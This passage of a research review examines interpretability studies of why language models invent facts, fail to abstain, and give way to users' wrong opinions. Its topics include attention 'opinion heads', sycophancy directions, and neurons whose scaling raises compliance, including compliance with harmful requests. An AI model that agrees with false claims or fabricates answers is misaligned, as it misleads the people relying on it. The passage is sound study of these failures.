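Both scores measure the share of the natural gap that the feature accounts for. An installation score of 1 means the feature's ordinary value is enough to reproduce the whole effect of an unknown name, and a removal score of 1 means the effect vanishes without the feature.

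Gemma abstained on 45 of 148 known names and 86 of 148 unknown ones, a gap of 41. Installing the unknown-name feature turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers, a net increase of 5 abstentions, or 12% of the gap. Removing the feature reduced abstentions by a net 3, or 7% of the gap.

Rescue tests whether an edit changes abstention through a particular feature. Che and Li make an edit in an earlier layer that makes an unknown name look more like a known one, which lowers abstention. They leave this edit in place and restore the feature to its original value in a later layer. If abstention returns, the earlier edit was working through the feature; otherwise, it was working some other way. The score is the share of the lost abstention that comes back.

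A sparse autoencoder might also split familiarity among several features, in which case testing only one would miss most of it. Che and Li therefore also tested a broader direction, the difference between average activity on unknown names and on known names. For comparison, they included 147 features that an earlier study of a very small model, Pythia-70M, had linked to grammar, specifically to choosing "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

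| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Broad direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Broad direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

None of the four scores for the published features is clearly different from zero. The broad directions have larger effects, but those effects are opposite in the two models.

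In Llama, the direction is nearly enough to cause abstention on its own. Installing it raised abstention on known names from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the usual 299 for unknown names. Removing it from the unknown-name questions lowered abstention only from 299 to 287, probably because other parts of the model carry the same information or compensate for its loss. In Gemma, removing the direction cut abstention on unknown names from 86 to 61 out of 148, while installing it raised abstention on known names only from 45 to 56. The direction therefore seems necessary for much of Gemma's abstention but not sufficient to cause it alone.

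Restoring the direction reversed little of the earlier edit's effect in either model. In Llama, the earlier edit reduced abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought back 13 of the 50 lost abstentions. In Gemma, it brought back 2 of 22. Most of the earlier edit's effect must have bypassed the direction at that position, or later layers must have compensated.

This evidence against a familiarity switch has several limits. The results for the published features come from only 148 pairs, and the interval for installing the unknown-name feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so that feature could still account for as much as a third of the gap. The paired questions also involve different people, films and places, so they may differ in more than familiarity. The comparison with grammar favors grammar, because it sets 147 features across six layers against one feature in one layer.

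As a further control, Che and Li computed a direction for refusing on instruction, using pairs of prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting this single direction to an ordinary value at a single token raised refusals by 29 points. One edit of natural size can therefore change what Gemma does, so the method alone does not easily explain the unknown-name feature's near-zero effect, which reflects something about the feature itself.

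So the unknown-name feature reliably indicates that Gemma doesn't know a name, and strongly activating it makes Gemma abstain, but Gemma seems to make little use of it without that intervention. According to Che and Li, two other 2026 audits had similar results. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects made-up names can differ from the one that controls refusal. Vicentino found that steering single features in a Qwen model did not improve its calibration, and that disabling several at once increased hallucination.

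The audit does not refute Anthropic's account, because Anthropic studied a different model with different tools, but it does make the chess answer weaker evidence. Making a model assert that Michael Batkin plays chess shows that those features can override abstention, but not that they are what fails when the model invents a fact on its own. The same caution applies to any claim that rests on scaling internal activity, including the one about H-Neurons.

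### Different replies to the same gap in knowledge

In Che and Li's unedited counts, Gemma gave a substantive answer to 62 of the 148 questions about unknown names and abstained on 45 of the 148 about known ones. Llama answered 101 of 400 about unknown names and abstained on 120 of 400 about known ones. Some of the abstentions on known names may be justified, because a model can know two facts about a film without knowing the third. But the answers about unknown names show that a model that lacks the knowledge may either answer or abstain.

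Models also differ from each other in this respect. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other named things. Each prompt gave a name and a short description, such as a job and an employer, and asked the model what it knew, with the instruction "If you do not recognize this entity, respond with 'unknown'". A judge model counted a reply as recognition only if it stated a specific, correct fact that the tested model could not have guessed from the description. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction, so the finer details warrant some caution.

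On average, models abstained more often as recognition fell. However, one group often abstained on obscure names, while another never abstained and wrote a confident biography for every name. Every model received the same instruction and names, so what the user wanted can't explain the difference.

The groups may also differ in how much they know, because the panel's models range from a few billion parameters to the largest available. But the name in the prompt explained 56% of the variation in whether a reply showed recognition, and the model answering explained only 9%. Differences in knowledge between the models therefore look too small to account for why some models often abstain and others never do.

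Of about 128,000 replies that gave an answer, about 44,000 contained no specific fact that the judge could verify. Not all of these were false, since a reply that only repeated the job description would also fail the check. If the counts cover all the names and models, about 40,000 other replies were abstentions. In that case, when models produced no verifiable fact, they would have answered slightly more often than they abstained, even though they were invited to write "unknown".

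The models did worse on news events. Li and Shi tested them on 258 events from 2021 to 2023, sorted by visits to the events' Wikipedia pages. For the least-visited tenth, the models showed recognition in 61% of replies, abstained in 12%, and answered without a verifiable fact in the remaining 27%. For the most-visited tenth, they answered without a verifiable fact in about 4% of replies.

The strongest models, at least, can distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones. In a separate test, Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which they knew more about. In 684 pairs that matched an invented name with one familiar to the model, the models chose the invented name or called it a tie only once. When both names were invented, they answered in at least 95% of cases that they recognised neither.

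Famous names misled the models more than invented ones did. The models' rankings closely followed how many of the 36 models knew a name, but were almost unrelated to how well the model itself had done on that name in the main test. That test measures a model's knowledge imperfectly, because it compares each reply with a reference text that may omit what the model learned. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect if familiarity comes from how widely a name appears and not from the facts stored with it. The misfires Anthropic reported occur under this condition.

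### Is answering by default a form of over-compliance?

Gao and colleagues would call inventing an answer over-compliance, since the model meets the expectation of an answer instead of stating that it has none. But some models in Li and Shi's test never abstained, even though the prompt told them what to write if they did not recognise the name. A model that invented a biography was therefore failing to follow an instruction, which is hard to explain as over-compliance.

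Over-compliance could still explain the result if the request for information outweighed the instruction about what to do without it. But anyone who holds this view must also explain why the request outweighs the instruction in some models and not in others. Calling the first group more over-compliant doesn't explain the difference unless there is some other sign of over-compliance. It would be such a sign if the models that never write "unknown" also gave way more readily to false opinions and harmful requests, but Li and Shi did not test this.

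The label "over-compliance" is even harder to apply to base models. When Ferrando and colleagues gave base Gemma an unfinished sentence about an obscure film, it completed the sentence with the wrong director. There was no question, no assistant and arguably no user to comply with. The model gave a false name because some name had to come next and it had not learned to produce anything else. Assistant tuning can teach a model to abstain, but if it does so too weakly, the earlier behaviour persists. This can happen even if the developer rewards nothing like deference, for example when grading gives credit only for right answers and none for "I don't know".

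These objections don't rule out one version of the claim, in which the user's wishes act on the step between recognition and reply. A model that registers a name as unfamiliar might abstain for a relaxed user but answer an insistent one. Researchers could test this by varying the pressure to answer, as with the form that needs a year, while recording the model's internal signs of familiarity. If abstention fell under pressure while those signs stayed the same, the difference could fairly be called over-compliance. If the pressure also increased the signs of familiarity, the fault would be in recognition. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Che and Li varied how much the user wanted an answer, so their results don't settle the question.

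Until someone shows such an effect, it is more accurate to call an unprompted false answer a failure to abstain. The term covers both a misfire on a half-familiar name and a model that never learned to abstain, without assuming that either involves pleasing people.

A recognition step does not explain how the user's sentence changes the answer from Canberra to Sydney. Australia is a very familiar name, so the step would allow an answer whether or not the user offers an opinion.

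## How a user's stated opinion changes the answer

If the user's mention of Sydney changes the answer, some attention heads must have carried that information to the position where the model produces its answer. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads and the layers where they act, using questions that a model answers correctly until the user names a wrong answer.

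### Three versions of each question

Chen and colleagues took 2,476 questions on science, medicine and engineering from MMLU, a widely used set of four-choice exam questions. They left out subjects such as mathematics that mostly need multi-step calculation. The plain prompt contains only the question, the choices and an instruction to answer. The opinion prompt adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. Both prompts end with the start of the model's reply, up to an opening bracket, so that the next token is a letter.

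Suppose the model answers (D), helium, to the plain prompt and (B), hydrogen, when the user suggests hydrogen. Comparing the two runs shows where the model's activity differs, but some of the difference is unrelated to opinions, because the parts that select an answer must behave differently whenever a model gives B instead of D.

A third prompt makes it possible to tell these differences apart. It contains no opinion but swaps the letters of two choices, leaving their text in place, so that helium becomes (B). A model that follows the content also moves from D to B, which is now the correct answer. Activity that helps change the answer in the opinion prompt but not in the label-swapped one is probably related to the opinion.

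Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still did so after every swap of the correct choice's letter or text with another choice's. This removed questions on which the model just favoured a letter. On 32.8% of the remaining questions, Llama 3.1 8B preferred at least one of the three wrong answers when the user named it. The experiments below use only these questions and, for each, the wrong answer that swayed the model most.

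### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues first used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token scores, as if the model ended there. At the last position, the four letters stayed about equally likely up to layer 16 of Llama's 32. From layer 17, the correct letter became the most likely in the plain run, and the user's letter became the most likely in the opinion run. Chen and colleagues call this step answer retrieval.

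The logit lens detects only information that already has the form of an answer. To look for an earlier influence, they ran the opinion prompt and patched in the residual stream from the plain run, at the last position and one layer at a time. Let Δ be the score of the original answer minus the score of the changed answer. Then

restoration = (Δ patched − Δ changed) / (Δ plain − Δ changed)

Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run, and a patch brings it to 1. Restoration is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has undone half of the change. If a patch at some layer has no effect, information about the opinion has not yet reached the last position, and later heads will still move it there.

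Restoration stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17 for the label-swapped prompt, but it began to rise around layer 12 for the opinion prompt. The last position therefore held information that would change the answer several layers before any letter was ahead. Chen and colleagues call the arrival of this information "opinion registration." They found the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where answer retrieval begins at layers 18 and 28, respectively.

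Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had placed the change later. They also applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, and scored each choice at each layer from 0 (least favoured) to 1 (most favoured). The scores with and without a user's opinion were similar in the early layers and separated around layers 16–19. After about layer 19, the runs with an opinion clearly favoured the user's answer. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw through the logit lens, but it misses the opinion's earlier arrival, which the logit lens can't detect.

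Wang and colleagues describe the effect as an override of learned knowledge. As they acknowledge, their curves suggest a slightly different account, in which the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt contains an opinion. Chen and colleagues' timing results explain why. The opinion reaches the last position before the later heads fetch an answer and influences which answer they fetch, so there is no finished correct answer to override.

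The causal test in *When Truth Is Overridden* adds little evidence about where in the model the opinion first takes effect. Wang and colleagues swapped activity between the plain and opinion runs at layer 32, the end of the model. Agreement fell by 36% when they put activity from the plain run into the opinion run, and rose to 47% when they did the reverse. Nearly all the computation is over by that layer, so a swap there changes the answer regardless of where the opinion first took effect.

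### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with single attention heads to find the components responsible. From layer 17 on, mostly the same heads mattered for the opinion prompt and the label-swapped prompt, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects. These answer retrieval heads seem to fetch whichever answer the model is going to give. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a small group of heads, the opinion heads, had a strong effect only when the prompt contained an opinion.

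Probes trained on the output of these heads support this division. In the opinion run, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's wrong answer but not the correct one. In the plain run, they strongly encoded neither. The answer retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

Chen and colleagues then removed the influence of the opinion heads in two ways. Patching gives a head the output it had in the plain run, which removes only the change the opinion caused. Ablation sets the head's output to zero, which also removes anything else the head does. Agreement starts at 100% because the experiment includes only questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer.

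| Model | Heads patched | Agreement left | Largest gain in accuracy under an opinion, one head ablated | Largest loss in plain accuracy, one head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Four of Llama's 1,024 attention heads account for most of the effect. In the other models, the effect is spread across more heads, and in Gemma it took twenty to bring agreement down to 13.1%. Ablating several heads together also removed most of the agreement in Llama and had little effect on plain accuracy.

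These results also help to distinguish sycophancy from general sensitivity to the prompt, where a known answer changes whenever the prompt does. Restoring four attention heads, which carry the answer the user named, reverses most of the changes. General sensitivity would not explain this, so the content of the opinion was usually responsible, at least in these questions.

### A pointer to the user's answer

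The user's sentence and the start of the model's reply share the words "I believe the answer is (", so a model could also produce B by continuing the repeated phrase, without treating the sentence as an opinion. Transformers contain attention heads, known as induction heads, that do this kind of copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely.

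To rule out simple copying, Chen and colleagues replaced the letter in the user's stated opinion with a description that shared no content words with the answer choice. For hydrogen, the user might say that the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects were the same as when the user gave a letter. When tested on repeated random tokens, none of the ten opinion heads in Llama met both standard criteria for an induction head.

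The heads also carried the user's opinion in other formats. On TriviaQA, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing a letter, and the user's wrong suggestion was another answer the model was likely to give. Eight of the ten heads were again the same. The overlap was also eight of ten when the model first answered correctly and the user then rejected that answer and proposed another. The TriviaQA result is the most relevant to the Sydney example, because that user names a city without offering a list of choices.

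Chen and colleagues also tested what information the heads pass on. They took a head's output from one TriviaQA question and inserted it into an unrelated one, with the user stating a different wrong opinion in each prompt. If the output contains the answer itself, the wrong answer from the first prompt should become more likely in the second. The answer retrieval heads had this effect, but the opinion heads' effect was only about a fifth as large. The opinion heads therefore seem mainly to carry a reference, something like "the answer the user named", which later layers use to find the answer in the prompt.

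On this account, the opinion heads mark Sydney as the user's candidate at the position where the reply will begin. The answer retrieval heads then retrieve Sydney instead of Canberra. The model can still store the fact that Canberra is the capital elsewhere.

### A stated answer without a user

Chen and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A base model has no convention for who "I" refers to, so they replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." They then retested the tuned model with the same wording. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions.

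Tuning strengthened these early heads. The ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The ten strongest answer retrieval heads had almost identical effects before and after tuning, at about 0.12. Tuning the model as an assistant therefore seems to leave answer selection unchanged but give more weight to an answer that the prompt asserts.

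The base model already has most of the mechanism for agreement, which complicates a simple division in which next-token training causes invented facts and later training causes agreement. In this test, the base model had no user to please, and repeating an answer that the text has just stated is a sensible way to continue a document. The name "opinion heads" may therefore be too narrow, because these heads might carry any answer that the prompt asserts, including one from a textbook or another person. Chen and colleagues compared only different ways for the user to state the answer.

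However, the model does not seem to weigh the user's opinion by its reliability, as a careful reader would by giving more weight to an expert's. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before giving a wrong answer. Agreement with that answer differed by at most 4.4% across the three levels in any of the seven models, and in Llama the internal activity for the three levels largely overlapped. Some of the introductions were oddly worded, such as "As a Capable in Econometrics", which may have weakened the effect.

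Wording mattered more than expertise. "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than attributing the belief to someone else. The models may be deferring to the person in the conversation, or they may treat a first-person statement as more relevant to the reply.

### "Are you sure?"

A user can also make a model abandon a correct answer without suggesting another. After a model answered correctly, Chen and colleagues had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, slightly more often than when a user named a wrong answer in a single message. Mistral changed its answer on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, which left too few Gemma cases to analyse.

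Across the early heads in Llama, the effect of a message that expressed only doubt had a correlation of only 0.27 with the effect of a message that proposed a particular wrong answer. Four heads were among the ten strongest for both messages. Some heads helped to change the answer when the user expressed only doubt, but worked against the change when the user named an alternative.

Several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user's challenge. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer, which leads the model to give a different one. This is reasonable, because the heads contain the right answer and also help move the model away from it. Measuring the original answer's score while changing these heads would test for suppression more directly.

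The difference between the two kinds of message is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a probe alone could give, because both conversations have the same structure and patching measures each head's effect on the answer. Llama uses mostly the original opinion heads when a second message names an alternative, so the presence of a second message can't explain the difference. A stronger test would disable the opinion heads and check whether Llama still changes its answer as often after "Are you sure?"

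If this result holds, sycophancy has more than one cause, even in a single model answering the same questions. A component that makes the model both invent facts and agree with an answer the user names might play little part in making it back down when the user expresses doubt. Anyone claiming a shared mechanism therefore has to specify which form of sycophancy the claim covers.

### Agreement and praise

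Vennemeyer and colleagues divided sycophancy by the kind of reply. They compared agreeing with a user's false claim (for example, that 18 − 12 is 5), agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user extravagantly. They computed a direction for each behaviour from the model's activity at the end of short exchanges they had constructed.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles). They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine similarity was about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both. Steering was also selective. Steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, while the largest effect on another behaviour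 averaged 1.0 point.

The evidence that praise and agreement are separate is fairly convincing, since the pattern also appeared in other models. It is less clear that agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones have separate mechanisms. Because the two cases differ in whether the claim is true, their directions may combine a shared agreement signal with a signal for truth.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Let **a** be the change in activity when the model agrees with the user, and **t** the change when its statement is true. Suppose the two changes simply add. The direction for false agreement is then proportional to **a** − **t**, and the direction for true agreement to **a** + **t**. Their dot product, which determines the cosine, is

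(**a** − **t**) · (**a** + **t**) = |**a**|² − |**t**|²

In early layers, where the model has not yet computed whether the claim is true, **t** is small and the two directions are nearly the same. Once **t** is as long as **a**, they are at right angles, even though the agreement signal has not changed. With only one mechanism for agreement, the calculation therefore reproduces the main pattern that Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

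The same account can explain the selective steering. Adding **a** − **t** pushes the language model towards both agreement and falsehood. Both effects favour agreeing with a false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true and may cancel. In the main experiment, agreement with true claims also had little room to rise, because the model already agreed with all of them.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested harder questions about common misconceptions, which they did not filter for ones the model could answer. This left more room for steering to change the replies. Steering against false agreement lowered the model's agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3% of replies, while true agreement barely moved, from 6.2% to 6.0%. The effect is selective but small, and a combination of agreement and truth signals could produce it.

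Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to Pandey (2026), who identified attention heads shared between sycophancy and lying. They say Pandey found the heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads may respond to whether a statement is true rather than to the user's opinion. This matters for whether over-compliance and failed retrieval share a mechanism, because a component that detects falsehood would appear in both sycophancy and invented facts without causing either.

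### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether giving in to a user on a fact resembles giving in on an opinion. In their factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, such as that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects it. In their opinion conversations, the user expresses a strong view and the assistant takes a more neutral position. In both cases, the user then objects by saying something like "That's not correct", and the tested model writes the next reply.

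They trained probes on the model's activity at the end of each reply to separate replies that gave way from replies that did not. The table gives the AUROC for probes trained on the same kind of conversation they were tested on and for probes trained on the other kind. The last column is for a simple classifier that uses only the words of the reply.

| Model and conversation tested | Probe, same kind | Probe, other kind | Words only |
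|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The probes transferred well between the two kinds of sycophancy in Gemma and much less well in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds in nearly the same way, while Llama represents them more distinctly. But a classifier that uses only the words does almost as well as the probes, especially in Gemma, where a reply that concedes to the user may begin with "You are absolutely right". The probes could therefore be detecting wording. They would show the same pattern of transfer if Gemma concedes in similar words in both kinds of conversation and Llama does not. Training the word classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would show how much of the pattern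 comes from wording.

Steering gives stronger evidence for the difference between the models. In Gemma, a direction learned from opinions could move the rate of factual sycophancy over a range of 64 percentage points, and a direction learned from facts could move it over 68. In Llama, the ranges were 11 and 22 points. For opinion sycophancy in Llama, the direction from opinions moved the rate by 59 points and the direction from facts moved it by 19.

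So two assistant models of fairly similar size may organise sycophancy differently. If so, finding that sycophancy and invented facts share components in one model would not establish that they do in another. However, the study can't show whether the models knew the facts, because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the first correction. The tested model might have been unable to supply that correction itself, and in some cases it may have abandoned a factual correction because it didn't know the fact.

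### When separable activity reflects different prompts

Baez and colleagues also trained a probe to tell factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy. It had an AUROC of 1.00 in both models, including Gemma, where they consider the two kinds closely aligned. This perfect separation doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because the probe could be using differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as whether the conversation is about the Nile or modern art.

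The same problem is more serious in *Gotta Catch them all*, which divides sycophancy into three modes: seeking harmony with the user, seeking approval or advantage, and avoiding conflict. To produce them in Gemma 2 9B, the researchers gave the model a description of a person with the relevant traits and told it to respond as that person would. They applied each description to the same 948 situations, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading figures.

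A linear probe identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 on, but a judge model that saw only the text matched 57.8% of replies to the right description. Guessing among the five descriptions in that test would give 20%. The judge classified 72% of approval-seeking replies correctly but only 19% of conflict-avoiding ones, which it often labelled as attempts to keep the peace.

The probe separated the characters perfectly and the judge separated them poorly, partly because the probe read the model's response to the prompt, while the judge saw only the reply. The probe measured activity at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed a description of its role and before it had written anything. Any model that represents its instructions should distinguish an anxious character from a charming one at that point. The difference between the two results is therefore weaker evidence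 than it appears that similar behaviour has different causes.

The researchers tried to rule out this explanation with 80 new situations without character descriptions. A new probe separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each mode had its own kind of situation, in which a vulnerable person wanted reassurance, there was a reward for agreeing, or a hostile person threatened confrontation. The probe may have distinguished these situations without detecting different forms of sycophancy.

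A better test is to apply a probe trained on the character descriptions to the new situations. Applied directly at layer 18, the probe was 35.0% accurate, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. After the researchers removed the overall difference between the two sets of activity, accuracy rose to 58.3%, and it reached 81.7% at layer 22. The descriptions and situations therefore have something in common, which might be a mode of sycophancy but might also be their subject matter. The description of the conflict-avoiding character and the situations meant to produce that mode both involve hostility and social risk.

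Gemma clearly represents the reasons a prompt gives for agreeing, but the interventions do not show that it has three separate mechanisms for producing agreement either. Removing the directions for a mode had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The modes also relied on largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the harmony-seeking mode, but none was specific to either of the other two.

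### Selecting questions the model knows

Chen and colleagues and Vennemeyer and colleagues mainly used questions the model could answer correctly. Vennemeyer and colleagues required the model to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and to assign it a clearly higher probability than the next candidate. Their results show that a model can agree with a falsehood even though it retrieves the fact when the user offers no opinion, so sycophancy does not require ignorance.

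A model that agrees with a user may still be failing to retrieve the fact when it answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the user's opinion redirects the attention heads that would otherwise fetch the correct answer, so the model does not retrieve a fact it has stored. It is therefore useful to distinguish retrieval failures caused by the user's opinion from those that would occur without it.

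"Retrieval" also means different things for multiple-choice and bare questions. In a four-choice question, the correct answer is already in the prompt, and the heads at the last position have to select it. A bare question about Australia's capital requires the model to recall Canberra from its parameters. The TriviaQA results suggest that the same opinion heads act in both cases. But Chen and colleagues located answer retrieval by swapping labels, which is possible only when the prompt lists the choices, so the precise sequence from layer 12 to layer 17 may not carry over to free recall.

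Wang and colleagues found that seven models agreed with a randomly chosen wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. They did not limit the questions to ones the models could answer correctly on their own. On a question it didn't know, a model guessing at random would choose the user's wrong answer a quarter of the time without being influenced, so the average does not measure how often a user's opinion overrides what a model knows.

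Suppose a user says "I think Halvard Brekke was born in 1869", and the model has no record of this engineer. The opinion heads might still mark 1869 as the user's candidate, and later heads would have little information that competes with it. That would make agreement easier, as Guo and colleagues' point about uncertainty suggests. But accepting the only date available could also be a sensible response to new information, and the right alternative would be for the model to say it can't confirm the date. Chen and colleagues' letter prompts don't allow that reply, so they provide no evidence about how an opinion affects abstention.

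When the user asks for Brekke's birth year without suggesting one, the opinion heads have no stated answer to carry, so they are unlikely to explain why the model produces 1871. Researchers could test this by disabling these heads and counting how often the model invents dates. If it invented dates as often as before but agreed less with answers the user suggests, the two errors would depend on at least partly different components.

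## The claim that the same neurons drive false answers and over-compliance

If Halvard Brekke's invented birth year and the Sydney reply share a cause, it is probably outside the opinion heads. Gao and colleagues propose a small group of feed-forward neurons, the H-Neurons, as a common cause of such errors. They found that the activity of fewer than one neuron in a thousand predicts whether a model's answer is false, and that amplifying those neurons makes the model more compliant on several other tasks.

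This claim is easier to judge if detection, localisation and control are treated separately. Researchers detect false answers if they can predict them from internal activity. They localise the cause if they can show that particular neurons matter and others do not. They control the behaviour if changing those neurons changes how often it occurs. Neurons can predict false answers without causing them, so detection alone does not show that changing those neurons would change the behaviour.

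### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each, with enough randomness for an uncertain model to vary its reply. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times, excluding questions on which it abstained. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the answer, such as "1871" in "He was born in 1871".

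A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its influence, because the pattern it adds to the residual stream may be large or small. Gao and colleagues therefore used a measure called CETT, which compares the size of one neuron's output with the size of its whole layer's output:

c = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its fixed pattern, y is the sum of the layer's neuron outputs, and double bars mean the length of a vector. With an activation of 2, a pattern of length 0.5 and a total output of length 20, c is 0.05. The measure ignores direction, so a neuron that makes the answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

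For each reply, they averaged c over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens, so the 2,000 replies gave 4,000 lists of neuron scores. Only the 1,000 lists from the answer tokens of false replies are positive examples. The lists from the remaining tokens are included as negative examples so that the classifier does not pick neurons that are active throughout a reply.

The classifier gives each neuron a weight θ and estimates the probability of a false answer as

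p = σ(θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + θ₃c₃ + …)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …), which drives most weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. By the published proportions, there are about 35 of them among the 348,160 feed-forward neurons of Gemma 3 4B, and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

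Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the sum of two scores, the classifier's accuracy on new examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. The second score favours neurons that can be suppressed without making the model's answers worse. This is a sensible precaution against damaging the model, but it also means that good TriviaQA performance after suppression partly results from how they selected the neurons.

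The second version of the paper still defines its labels inconsistently. The formula gives 1 to the answer tokens of faithful replies and 0 to those of false ones, which is the reverse of the surrounding text. A sentence in the methods also describes the neurons as more active on faithful outputs. If the code followed the formula, the selected neurons would mark correct answers, and the later experiments would need the opposite interpretation. The rest of the paper treats them as markers of false answers, so this is probably a misprint.

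### How well the neurons detect false answers

Gao and colleagues then tested each classifier on single replies, half of them true and half false, so guessing would be right half the time. Besides TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they used BioASQ, a biomedical question set, and questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an invented medicine. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

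| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
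| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

In every model, classifiers using the H-Neurons are 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate on real questions than classifiers using random neurons. That is a solid result for so few neurons, but the classifiers still misjudge between a sixth and slightly over a third of replies.

The results for invented entities are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons do better than random ones in all models and settings, but on this test Llama 3.1 8B's H-Neurons did worse than both random neurons and guessing. No answer about an invented medicine can be correct, so the faithful replies were presumably abstentions. If so, this is the only detection test that compares answering with declining, and Llama's neurons fail it while those of the larger models pass easily. If the set instead contained only fabricated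 answers, accuracy is just the share the classifier flagged, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

### Scaling the neurons

To test whether the H-Neurons control the model's behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of each one by a number α between 0 and 3 as the model ran. At 0 the neurons contribute nothing, at 1 the model is unchanged, and at 3 each neuron contributes about three times as much as usual. They measured a "compliance rate" on four tests.

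FalseQA uses questions with a false premise, and the model complies if it answers without correcting the premise, for instance by describing a cat's feathers. In one part of FaithEval, the model gets a passage of made-up information and a multiple-choice question about it. The model complies if it chooses the answer that the passage supports. In the sycophancy test, the user responds with the "Are you sure?" challenge that Chen and colleagues used, and the model complies if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The last test measures how often the model goes along with harmful requests that it should refuse.

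Compliance generally rose on all four tests as α increased, and fell when Gao and colleagues suppressed the neurons. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 1 to 3 increased compliance by about 6 points in the smaller models and 5 in the larger ones. Some curves were irregular. For example, as amplification increased, Gemma 3 4B gave way to pushback more often at first and then less often.

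None of the four tests asks plain factual questions like the one about Brekke, so the experiments show only that the neurons detect false answers and that scaling them affects compliance. To show that the same neurons drive both false answers and over-compliance, scaling would also have to change how often the model makes up facts. FalseQA comes closest to testing this, because a model that describes a cat's feathers has stated a falsehood, but the same model might correctly answer that cats have no feathers if asked directly.

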